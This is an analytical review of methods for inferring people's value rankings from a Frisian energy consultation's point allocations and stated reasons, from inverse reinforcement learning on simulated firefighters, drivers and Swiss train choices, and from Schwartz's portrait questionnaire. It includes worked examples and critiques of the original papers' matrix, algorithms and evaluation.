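Residents gave their points to options, so a method that uses the points needs a record of which values are relevant to each option. The value-option matrix records this in ones and zeros. The researchers entered a one wherever the annotators had found a value in at least 20 reasons for an option, across all participants. The table shows each entry with the number of labels behind it in brackets.

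| Value | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Residents do it | 3. Market decides | 4. Few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Energy provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
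| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

Both versions of the paper place the 349 leadership labels under option 3, the market, in the text but under option 1 in the tables. The tables must be right, because their column totals add up only if the labels are under option 1. The 2022 paper also has a 1 for cooperation under option 4, which had only 17 labels. The rule requires a 0, which the 2024 paper has.

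The matrix discards a lot of information. Under option 1, leadership has 349 labels and self-determination has 35, but both get a one. The fixed minimum of 20 labels also makes it easier for a value to get a one under options that attracted many reasons. Self-determination makes up 6% of the labels for option 1 and 10% of those for option 6, yet it gets a one for option 1 and a zero for option 6. It gets a one for storage with exactly 20 labels, so a minimum of 21 would make that a zero.

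The matrix also cannot show that an option harms a value. The annotators labelled a value only where it supported the resident's choice, so a one means that people cited the value in the option's favour. If someone gave the market nothing because she thought it would ruin the landscape, the matrix cannot record that reason.

Every resident starts with the same matrix, which some of the methods then adjust to fit her. Liscio and colleagues mention other starting points, including an earlier consultation, residents' own statements about their values, an estimate by policymakers, and separate estimates for demographic groups. The demographic estimates seem least promising for Súdwest-Fryslân, where Itten and Mouter found that personal characteristics explained very little of how people divided their points.

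### Five methods

Method C uses only the choices. It assumes that residents' points fully reflect their values, and gives each value the points of every option that the matrix links to it:

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{o} VO(v,o) \times c_o$$

Here $VO(v,o)$ is the matrix entry for value $v$ and option $o$, and $c_o$ is the number of points the resident gave that option. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who divides her points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 over the six options. The entry for nature and landscape is 1 for every option except the third, so this value scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, leadership 60 and self-determination 30, and these scores determine the ranking.

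Method M uses only the stated reasons, which the papers call motivations. It counts how often the resident names each value and ranks the values by that count. It ignores the points, so a reason for an option with 5 points counts as much as a reason for an option with 95.

The other three methods combine the two kinds of evidence. TB, for "tie-breaker", takes an existing ranking, such as the one from C, and breaks only its ties. If the resident named only one of two tied values anywhere, that value moves ahead. If she named both or neither, they stay tied.

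MC gives stated reasons priority over choices. It also starts from an existing ranking, and identifies values the resident didn't mention that rank above one she named. Under MC, this is a sign that the matrix is wrong about her, so the method changes the unmentioned value's one to a zero for the option she was explaining and recalculates all the scores.

MO compares the reasons a resident gave for different options. Suppose she supports one option because of leadership and another because of self-determination, and the matrix links both values to both options. Her first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her, and her second suggests the opposite. MO resolves the conflict by treating each value as relevant only to the option for which she named it. It sets the other two matrix entries to zero and recalculates the scores.

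The papers also test a combination that applies MO, then MC, then TB. TB comes last because it doesn't change the matrix, so it can't affect the other two. Liscio and colleagues also tried MC before MO and got consistently worse results. The combination reduced the average number of ones in a resident's matrix from 21 to about 16.

### A worked example

The arithmetic in this example applies the two papers' rules to an invented resident's answers and appears in neither paper. She gives 60 points to option 1 because she wants someone to take charge, and 40 to option 2 because she wants residents to decide for themselves. An annotator labels her reasons "leadership" and "self-determination".

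| Value | C | M (mentions) | MO | MO, then MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Leadership | 100 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Self-determination | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The matrix links all five values to both of her options, so C gives each value 60 + 40 = 100 points and ties them all. M ranks the two values she named joint first. Applying TB to the ranking from C gives the same result as M. MC leaves the ranking from C unchanged because it acts only when an unmentioned value ranks strictly above one she named.

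MO makes her ranking worse. It assumes that leadership was relevant only to option 1 and self-determination only to option 2, so they drop to 60 and 40. The three values she never mentioned keep their 100 points, so the two she cares about enough to mention rank below them.

MC can then correct this. Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, and cooperation now rank above the values she named, so MC sets the entries for those three values to zero for both options. The final ranking is leadership first, self-determination second, and the other three tied for last. TB doesn't change this ranking because she named none of the tied values.

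This result is better than M's because it uses her points to put leadership ahead of self-determination. But a much simpler rule, which neither paper tests, would have given the same scores. That rule gives each value the points of the option for which she named it.

For other residents, the simple rule and the combination give different results. Suppose someone gives 70 points to storage, because villages could share a battery, and 30 to a few large sites, because that would spare the landscape. Her reasons are labelled "cooperation" and "nature and landscape". The simple rule puts cooperation first with 70 points. The combination ranks nature and landscape first, cost-effectiveness second and cooperation third, although she never mentioned cost and gave cooperation as the reason for most of her points. The matrix has a zero for cooperation and storage, and the methods can turn ones into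 zeros but not the reverse. This problem affects people whose reasons are unusual. Of the 2,098 labels, 99 (about 5%) fall where the matrix has a zero.

Another problem with the printed algorithm for MC is that it omits a check. According to the description in words, MC removes a value only if the resident never named it, but the algorithm removes any value that ranks above one she named. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to option 1, for both leadership and cost-effectiveness, and 40 to option 4 without a reason. C gives cost-effectiveness 100 points and leadership 60. The printed algorithm then removes cost-effectiveness from option 1. This leaves cost-effectiveness with 40 points, below cooperation and self-determination, which still have 60 each even though she never mentioned them. Anyone who reimplements MC should follow the description in words.

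### What choices alone can show

Cost-effectiveness has a one for every option, so its score under C is always 100, the sum of all the points and the highest possible score. C therefore ranks cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for every resident, even one who wrote that cost should not matter.

The matrix also rules out many other rankings. Cooperation has a one wherever leadership does and another for option 6, so C can never rank leadership above cooperation. For the same reason, it can never rank self-determination above nature and landscape. Of the 120 possible rankings without ties, C can produce only five. None of them has leadership higher than third, although the annotators found leadership in the reasons far more often than cooperation.

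Ties are also common. C ties all five values for anyone who supports only options 1 and 2, as the first invented resident does, and those two options together received more than half of all the points.

This matters most for the 500 or so participants who gave points but wrote no reasons. M has nothing to count for them, so it ties all five values. Without reasons, TB, MC and MO return the same ranking as C, with cost-effectiveness first or tied for first, whatever these people chose. With this matrix, it would be better to record their rankings as unknown.

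A less crude matrix would help. Liscio and colleagues suggest replacing the ones and zeros, for example with comparisons between every pair of values. A simpler change would be to use each value's share of the labels for an option. Leadership would then count for 0.58 under option 1 and 0.07 under option 2. For the resident who split her points 60–40, leadership would score about 37, self-determination 24, cooperation 17, cost-effectiveness 15, and nature and landscape 7. This ranking uses only her points, and its top two values are the two she named. However, this method assumes that she thinks like the average supporter of the options she chose, so it can't distinguish between two neighbours who make the same choice for different reasons.

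### How well the rankings match human judgement

To evaluate the methods, the researchers asked two people who knew the consultation to judge individual residents' values. The evaluators read a resident's choices and reasons, then compared up to four pairs of values for that resident. They could rank either value higher, call the two equal or answer "I do not know". They had not seen the rankings and did not know how the methods worked.

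The evaluators made 1,047 judgements, of which 281 were "I do not know", leaving 766. Both evaluators gave a usable answer to 269 questions, and they agreed on 122 of these (45%). Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.247. The main results use only the 122 agreed judgements. Liscio's dissertation gives the percentages below, and the last column converts them into numbers of judgements.

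| Method | Matches evaluator 1 | Matches evaluator 2 | Matches both, where they agreed | Out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO, then MC, then TB | 63.0% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 87 |
| M | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 84 |
| MC | 55.0% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 73 |
| TB | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% | 54 |
| C | 23.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% | 33 |
| MO | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 27 |

The combination matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as C (3.31 times in the 2022 paper, which used a slightly different matrix). But C is a very weak baseline. It matched fewer judgements than picking at random from the three possible answers, which would match about a third. Many of C's failures were ties rather than reversed rankings, since TB changes only ties and raised the number of matches from 33 to 54.

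M is a better baseline, and the combination beat it by only three judgements out of 122, which could easily be chance. Liscio and colleagues also tried the steps in both orders and kept the order with better results, which gives the combination a small advantage. They describe its lead over M as slight and say it needs confirming with other data.

The evaluation also favours methods that use stated reasons, because the evaluators had read those reasons. Suppose a resident wrote that the municipality should take charge, and an evaluator has to say whether leadership or cooperation matters more to her. The evaluator will almost certainly say leadership because the resident wrote about it, and M gives the same answer for the same reason. Their agreement shows that M interprets a reason much as a human reader does, but the resident herself might have given a different answer.

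The main comparison used only judgements on which the evaluators agreed, which probably strengthens this effect. Evaluators are more likely to agree when a reason plainly names only one of the two values, which is also when M works best. When all their answers were included, the combination matched only 63% of one evaluator's answers and 51% of the other's. The pairs came from cases where the methods gave different rankings, so none of these percentages measures how accurate a method would be on an ordinary pair of values.

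The evaluators' frequent "I do not know" points to a weakness in all the methods, which always return a complete ranking. When M ties three values at the bottom because a resident mentioned none of them, the ranking looks the same as that of someone who considered all three and found them equally unimportant. For most purposes, these two people should have different records. An organiser could distinguish them by marking a pair of values as undecided whenever the resident named neither.

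The choice of method also affects the average ranking the municipality gets for its residents. C ranks leadership last, though not significantly below self-determination, while M ranks it first by a significant margin. The combination puts cost-effectiveness and nature and landscape at the top, and the other three values don't differ significantly from each other. M and the combination therefore differ on whether residents care most about leadership, even though they matched the evaluators almost equally often. One likely cause is that some residents named few or none of the five values. M leaves most of these residents' values tied, whereas the combination falls back on the matrix, which favours cost-effectiveness.

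M's result isn't necessarily right, since the name of the first option may have prompted many of the mentions of leadership. A council that saw only one of these averages couldn't tell how much it depended on the method, so organisers should show results from at least two methods.

### Do stated reasons show what people value?

The case for giving stated reasons priority comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". On his account, valuing something includes seeing it as a source of reasons for action and taking it into account when it is relevant. A person can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for herself, which counts against the view of some other philosophers that valuing is a kind of desire.

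Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who values online privacy. We would expect her to bring up privacy when she and her friends discuss what people share on social media. She may still share a photo from her conference presentation because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if privacy never influenced her deliberation, she probably wouldn't value it at all.

From this, the researchers conclude that if someone bases a choice on deliberation about her values, those values will show in the reason she gives. Scheffler's claim alone doesn't support this conclusion. The resident must also have deliberated before choosing and written down what she considered, but a short answer in a text box may contain only the first thing that came to mind. MC also works only if the values she named matter more to her than those she left out. Alice is a counterexample to that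 last assumption. She could explain her photo by saying that she cares about privacy but wanted people to see her talk. A program that only looks for named values would identify both, but not which one she ranked higher.

The opposite mistake can happen when a resident leaves out a value because she thinks it is too obvious to mention. All six options were ways of generating sustainable energy, so a resident whose main concern is the climate might have written only about who should be in charge. M would then wrongly rank leadership first.

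Deliberation is also only part of valuing. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes three kinds of disposition that usually come with valuing something: how a person acts, what she feels and what she gives weight to when deciding. Its main example is Barak, who has become depressed. He no longer makes an effort in his relationship, responds little to his partner's ups and downs and gives her needs no special weight, but he sincerely says he values the relationship.

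Whether Barak values the relationship depends on what valuing is. If it consists of these dispositions, he has lost nearly all of them, and his words can't make up for that. If it is an underlying mental state that represents the relationship as valuable, he may still have it, and his sincere statement is evidence that he does.

The same question arises for a resident who writes warmly about the landscape but gives most of her points to options that she knows will spoil it. Her points count against her words on the first view, but her words may be the better evidence on the second. MC always gives priority to the words, which is too simple on either view because people's behaviour is at least some evidence of what they value.

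A more basic objection comes from Jonathan Haidt, who argued in a 2001 paper that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions and that people usually reason afterwards to justify them. If so, a stated reason may show which arguments a resident finds respectable rather than what led her to choose. The consultation was open to such rationalisation because participants divided their points before explaining their choices. For example, someone might support the residents' option because her neighbours do, then look for a reason and settle on self-determination.

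Haidt's theory may apply less well here because it is about moral judgement. Dividing 100 points after comparing the effects of six energy policies is a slower and more practical task than reacting to a story about wrongdoing. Many residents had probably also argued about wind farms for years, so they may have had their reasons ready before they saw the options. But it is hard to tell from a written answer whether the resident thought of the reason before or after choosing.

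People may also write what they expect others to approve of. A homeowner who fears that turbines will lower the price of her house may write about the beauty of the landscape, because that sounds better to the officials who will read it. She would assign the same points whichever reason she gave, but M would rank nature and landscape first for her. The error is unlikely to cancel out across residents, since most people will prefer to give public-spirited reasons over selfish ones.

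Liscio and colleagues reply to Haidt in a footnote that they do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions, and that they treat valuing as a deliberative process to support and legitimise participation. This is a good answer if the municipality wants to know which reasons residents are willing to give in public. A council can reasonably respond to an argument about the landscape without asking what motivates it, and residents can hold the council to the reasons it accepted.

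The reply does not help with the other main use of the rankings, anticipating what residents will want in later decisions. The homeowner who wrote about the landscape may accept an ugly project far from her house and oppose a pretty one next door. We need to know why she chose as she did to predict her answer. Liscio and colleagues recommend the rankings for this use too, so they can't set motives aside entirely.

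The organisers of a future consultation could test part of this by asking a random half of the participants what matters to them before they see the options, and the other half only after they have divided their points. If the two groups named the same values about equally often, and the early answers predicted the points well, the reasons would probably be more than rationalisations. If leadership came up mainly among people who had just supported "The municipality takes the lead", the organisers should trust the reasons less.

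Even then, the right balance between stated reasons and choices will differ from person to person. Some residents write their reasons carefully but divide their points in a hurry, and others do the reverse. Liscio therefore suggests letting people say how much weight a system should give to each. MC does not allow this because it always gives priority to stated reasons.

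## Learning a person's value weights from observed behaviour

A resident divides her 100 points once, but she may drive to work hundreds of times a year, choosing a route each time. A long record of these choices can reveal how much weight she gives each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed a method for estimating such weights from behaviour.

### What a value means and how much it matters

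In their model, the grounding of each value scores every action, such as driving along a street. A trip's score for a value is the sum over all its streets, and a person's value system is a set of weights that combines the values into one total:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{i} w_i \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} R_i(s,a)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trip, $R_i(s,a)$ is the score for value $i$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $w_i$ is the person's weight for that value. The model assumes she chooses the trip with the highest total weighted score. Weights can't be negative, so the model can represent her as indifferent to sustainability but not as opposed to it. Anything outside the list of values, such as a fondness for one road, can only affect her choice between trips with equal totals.

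An algorithm has to learn what each value means in the domain and how much weight each person gives it. The model assumes that everyone shares the same meanings but has their own weights.

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) describe two communities that disagreed about what fairness meant in uHelp, their app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant a balance between giving and taking, so that nobody kept asking for help without offering any. A community that supported older people rejected this definition because the older people usually asked for help without volunteering. It defined fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Members of both communities could care equally about fairness and still judge the same behaviour differently.

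Even when people agree on what a value means, they can measure it in several ways. Osman and d'Inverno compare a member's requests for help either with how often she offered to help or with how often someone accepted her offer. Suppose Maria asks for help five times and offers it ten times, but others accept only two of her offers. She gives more than she takes if we count all her offers, but less if we count only the accepted ones.

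A bad grounding leads to inaccurate weights. If a municipality measured "nature and landscape" by the area of land that turbines occupy, a resident who minds seeing them from her kitchen might often support options that score badly on that measure. The algorithm would then assign a low weight to the landscape for her, even though she cares about it.

### Working out a weight from two choices

Suppose a driver chooses between routes that score from 0 to 1 on speed and on low emissions. Her weights add up to 1, so if $w$ is her weight on speed, her weight on low emissions is $1-w$. She takes a route that scores 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on low emissions, and passes up one that scores 0.4 and 0.6. If she always chooses the higher total, then

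$$0.8w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.4w + 0.6(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. She could still rank either value first. On another day she chooses (0.5, 0.7) over (0.7, 0.5), which means that $w$ is below 1/2. Her weight on speed is therefore between 0.43 and 0.50. Low emissions matter slightly more to her, although she took the faster and dirtier route the first time.

Real drivers are less consistent, and one careless choice could leave no weight that fits them all. Researchers therefore usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes don't. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

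$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistent the person is. When $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. If A's total is 0.1 higher than B's, she chooses A 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 10 and practically always when it is 100.

Under this model, the two choices make some weights more likely than others but no longer rule any out. If $\beta$ is 100, the most likely weight on speed is about 0.46, so low emissions still come first. If $\beta$ is 10, it is about 0.54, and speed comes first. The routes in her first choice differed more, so the noisier model ($\beta = 10$) gives that choice more influence. Two choices are very little evidence, and with $\beta$ at 10 they fit a weight of 0.54 only slightly better than 0.46. But the example shows that an assumption about how often people make mistakes can reverse the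 estimated ranking.

### The two algorithms

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the groundings first. They ask experts to compare pairs of trips and rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better one trip serves the value than the other, with 0.5 meaning that both serve it equally well. In principle they could instead observe people who care about only one value, but those people's choices would show only which option is best. If someone always picks option *a*, we can't tell how *b* compares with *c*.

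1. A neural network gives every action a provisional score for one value.
2. The algorithm adds up the scores for each trip and predicts the experts' answer for each pair. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta$ set to 1, so a trip that scores one point higher should get 0.73.
3. It adjusts the network to bring the predictions closer to the experts' answers, and repeats these steps.

The experts have to say how much better one trip is than another because weights represent how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. If we know only that one route is more comfortable, we can't tell how much lost time its comfort could make up for. The paper proves that if the comparisons link all the trips, directly or through other trips, a network that fits the comparisons perfectly gives each trip its true score plus the same constant. The constant doesn't affect which trip scores higher.

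If a score depends linearly on three features, such as time, fuel and discomfort, comparisons among four well-chosen trips are enough to learn the weights. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the score is linear or which trips to choose, and the experiments used thousands of pairs.

Experts may also struggle to give such exact answers. The paper suggests asking people to rate each trip on an ordinary scale and converting the ratings, which is much easier but brings back the problem of units. If raters use the whole scale for comfort but only the middle of it for efficiency, the learned scores will exaggerate differences in comfort, and the weights will be wrong.

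Once the groundings are in place, the second algorithm estimates a person's weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

1. It counts how often she takes each action in each situation.
2. It starts from provisional weights and works out how often someone with those weights would take each action, assuming that better actions are more likely.
3. It raises the weights of values that her real actions serve better than the simulated ones, and lowers the others.
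4. It repeats this until the two sets of counts match as closely as possible.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Both experiments used simulated people whose value weights the researchers had chosen, so the researchers could check the estimates against the true weights. Simulated firefighters responding to a fire in a high-rise building could evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it directly, prepare equipment or gather information. Their two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk.

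The algorithm learned the groundings from 10,000 pairs of action sequences. The learned scores, combined using the firefighters' true weights, correctly predicted about 99% of preferences between the sequences in new random pairs. The estimated weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones for all six types of firefighter.

This precision depended on giving the algorithm each firefighter's complete policy, the exact probability of every action in all 400 possible situations. A real observer would have only a sample of the firefighter's actions. Firefighters with opposite rankings behaved quite similarly. Changing the weights from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 raised the average professionalism score by about 2% and lowered the proximity score by about 4%. An observer who saw only a few dozen incidents could easily miss this difference.

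The second experiment used a road network based on part of Shanghai, with 714 road segments. Drivers weighed sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (better on slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The algorithm learned the groundings almost perfectly from 7,000 pairs and then reproduced every driver's routes, apart from routes that tied, but it didn't always recover the weights. The table lists the weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order, with estimates averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the share of random trip pairs for which the estimate predicted the driver's preference.

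| True weights | Estimated weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row gives sustainability no weight, but the algorithm estimated 15%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this error to the correlation between the values. Faster roads tend to save both fuel and time, so drivers who want either take many of the same roads. This driver's trips had almost the same average scores as those of the driver with equal weights, differing by at most 0.002 on any of the three values.

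The estimated rankings were more accurate than the estimated weights. For all ten simulated drivers, the average estimate never reversed two values that the driver weighted differently. The predictions were also good, as long as the roads stayed the same. But if some drivers switched to electric cars, or the city built a fast road on which cars used more fuel, the link between time and fuel would weaken. The estimate would then predict that the driver in the last row would give up some time to save fuel, which she would never do.

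The simulated drivers were also designed to follow the model. The experiments show that the algorithm can infer the weights when behaviour comes from a weighted sum, but they don't show that people behave this way. According to the paper, the algorithm has not yet been tested on real sequences of actions.

### Groups with different weights

A handful of choices is too little to pin down one person's weights. If many people have similar weights, though, an algorithm can pool their choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that a society agrees on what its values mean but contains several groups that weight them differently. Their method learns the groundings, the groups and each group's weights together:

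1. It starts with provisional groundings and several sets of weights.
2. It assigns each person to the set of weights that best predicts her choices.
3. It adjusts each set to fit its members, and pushes the two most similar sets apart. It gives priority to keeping the groundings consistent with the comparisons for each value.
4. It repeats the assignment and the adjustment. Now and then it adds or removes a group at random, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor solution.

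The data came from a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined these values themselves, so the travellers never said what comfort meant to them.

With everyone in one group, the weights predicted 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. With three groups, the figure was 84.5%.

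| Group | Average number of travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Mainly time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Mainly cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The researchers partly decided the number of groups themselves, since the algorithm always used as many as it was allowed. Their own index, which is higher when groups fit their members and differ from each other, was highest for two groups. They chose three because two groups predicted only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than one group did.

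The groups make some sense given people's reasons for travelling, which the algorithm had no data on. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, twice their overall share, though that is only about six people. These patterns also suggest that the weights partly reflect the trip, since the same person may put time first on a work trip their employer pays for and cost first on a personal trip.

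The heavy weight on comfort is harder to trust. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter time between trains. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both, the algorithm could rank either one as more comfortable. When all the travellers were in one group, comfort got 99% of the weight, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the algorithm exploited this freedom. If so, the learned measure of comfort may partly reflect whichever routes the travellers chose.

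Fixing the groundings before looking at anyone's choices would prevent this, but it made the predictions worse, at 75.0% with one group. An example from the paper's supplement shows why. Option A is best on the first value and worst on the second, B is the reverse, and C is in between on both. If A scores (1, 0) and B scores (0, 1), C can score either (0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. With (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce that order. With (0.3, 0.7), no weights can, because C's total always falls between the totals of A and B. Groundings can therefore match the rankings on each value and still not fit the person's choices. But if choices help determine the groundings, the meaning of a value is no longer separate from its importance.

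The researchers also trained a single model on the choices without reference to values. It predicted 96.4% of them, but its scores matched the definitions of time, cost and comfort in only about half of cases or fewer. These percentages appear to describe the choices used to train the models, so some of the flexible model's lead may come from memorisation. Even so, the gap suggests that a weighted sum of three values leaves out much of what the travellers cared about.

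In February 2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extended the method to sequences of actions, again with simulated people. Comparisons collected in advance may not cover the situations that people later get into, so the new algorithm keeps collecting more. It learns how each group would behave, samples action sequences from that behaviour, and collects people's comparisons of them on each value and overall.

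In a test with 15 firefighters, the algorithm predicted 96.8% of preferences in new comparisons, compared with 91.5% for the 2025 method. For 28 cars that weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort, it predicted 90.8%, compared with 77.1%. Some of this improvement may come from having more data. The cars had 14 different sets of weights, but the algorithm found only four to six groups, partly because it favours a short description by design. In some runs, two groups had different weights but behaved identically.

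### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. This part of the problem is manageable because an observer can rule out the trivial rewards, then narrow down the rest by watching the person make more varied choices.

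Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem is much worse when we don't know how rational the person is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To explain what someone does, an observer needs an account of her preferences and an account of how she turns preferences into actions, including her mistakes.
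2. The observer sees only the actions, so every pair of accounts that produces the same actions fits equally well.
3. Some of these pairs are absurd. A driver who always takes the motorway may be perfectly rational and want to be on the motorway. She may hate it and always choose the worst route by her own standards. Or she may have no preferences and simply do it.
4. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.
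5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The absurd ones need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of her preferences and her biases has to contain more.
6. The observer therefore has to assume something about her rationality or her preferences that her behaviour can't confirm.

The claim about simplicity is the easiest to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends somewhat on the programming language. A realistic explanation might be shorter than the absurd ones in a language with human psychology built in, but building it in means making the kind of assumption that they argue we need.

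A driver who cares equally about speed and emissions, but notices only half the difference in emissions between routes, will choose the same routes as a well-informed driver who cares twice as much about speed as about emissions. Recording more trips would not distinguish the two. Even if the designers of a navigation system knew which driver she was, they would still have to decide whether to give her the fast routes she chooses or the cleaner ones she would want if she knew the full difference in emissions.

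The algorithms above avoid the difficulty by assuming that everyone either wants the listed values or is indifferent to them, and that everyone chooses well by their own weights, apart from random errors. The first assumption rules out the driver who hates every route she takes, but not the one who misjudges emissions. The algorithm would rank speed first among that driver's values.

One reply is to use people's stated reasons as extra evidence. If the driver says she had no idea the motorway was so bad for the climate, we have grounds for thinking she misjudged its impact. Speaking is also behaviour, so this works only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Most of us make that assumption every day, and it is much weaker than assuming perfect rationality.

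Another approach is to make explicit assumptions about error and test what can be tested. Suppose one route scores 0.8 on speed and 0.6 on low emissions, and another scores 0.6 and 0.4. If a driver wants both speed and low emissions, the first route is better by 0.2 for any weights that add up to 1, so choosing the second must be a slip. If she does so 12% of the time, her $\beta$ is about 10, and the pairwise-choice model can use this measured error rate instead of a guessed one. But this method measures only random slips, and a driver who consistently underestimates emissions by half may make very few of them.

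Designed choices, like those in games with known payoffs, can help separate consistent errors from values. A navigation app could offer routes that save fuel but not time, which the simulated road network seldom did. It could also show the emissions of each route to a random half of its users. If those users switched to cleaner routes, the others were probably underestimating emissions. An observer would still have to assume that the display corrected a mistake and didn't just make people feel watched.

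Such an experiment is often impossible, for example when the only data are last year's trips. It is then more honest to report the range of weights that explain the trips about equally well. For the driver in the last row of the road-network table, that range would include a sustainability weight of zero and one of nearly a third.

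## Estimating values by questionnaire or conversation

When a driver's trips fit a wide range of weights, the obvious next step is to ask her what matters to her. Few people could state their weights, so psychologists ask easier questions and infer people's priorities from the answers. Researchers have also started using language models to infer priorities from ordinary conversation, without asking about values.

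### Schwartz's portrait questionnaire

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four questionnaires that Schwartz developed to measure the values on his list. The most detailed is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers the 19 narrower values. Each of its 57 sentences describes someone to whom one thing is important. One might describe a woman who likes to enjoy herself (hedonism), and another a woman who tries not to get on anybody's nerves (conformity). Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

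An older questionnaire by Schwartz asks people to rate abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth". This works only if they have already put their values into words. With the portraits, they only have to recognise themselves in a description of someone else.

Each value has three sentences, and its score is the average of the three answers. The scorer then usually centres the scores, which means subtracting the person's average answer across the whole questionnaire. Suppose it covered only three values, and two residents, Femke and Jelle, had these scores:

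| Value | Femke | Jelle | Femke, centred | Jelle, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 5 | 4 | −0.67 | +1 |
| Deciding for oneself | 6 | 2 | +0.33 | −1 |
| Security | 6 | 3 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Average | 5.67 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Femke has the higher raw score for nature because she gives high marks to everything, but nature is her lowest value and Jelle's highest. Jelle would be more likely than Femke to accept less security in order to protect nature, and only the centred scores show this.

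Centring subtracts the same number from each of a person's scores, so it never changes the order of their values. Organisers can skip it if they need only individual rankings, but they need it to compare people or groups. Centring also discards some information. Someone who answers 6 throughout and someone who answers 2 throughout both end up with zeros, although the first may really care more about everything. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes keeping the raw scores instead and including each person's average as a separate variable in the analysis. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

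Most respondents (90%) finish the questionnaire in four to eight minutes, and it is available in 45 languages. Everyone answers questions about every value, so the questionnaire could have produced rankings even for the Frisian participants who wrote no reasons.

The scores are imprecise. Schwartz reports an average reliability, or alpha, of 0.72 across the 19 values, with a range of 0.48 to 0.84. Alpha is higher when answers to questions about the same value are more strongly correlated. If people's scores for a value have a standard deviation of one point, an alpha of 0.72 implies a typical error of about half a point. When a person's scores for two values differ by only a third of a point, ranking one above the other is therefore little better than guessing. Neighbouring values can also be hard to distinguish. Schwartz examined 90 samples, and all 19 values were distinct in only 65% of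 them.

Ratings also don't require trade-offs, so a resident can say that every portrait is very much like her, whereas the consultation made people choose by limiting them to 100 points. Schwartz notes that ratings measure each value's absolute importance and rankings measure its relative importance, although researchers can derive one person's priorities from her ratings.

### Asking about values inside a scenario

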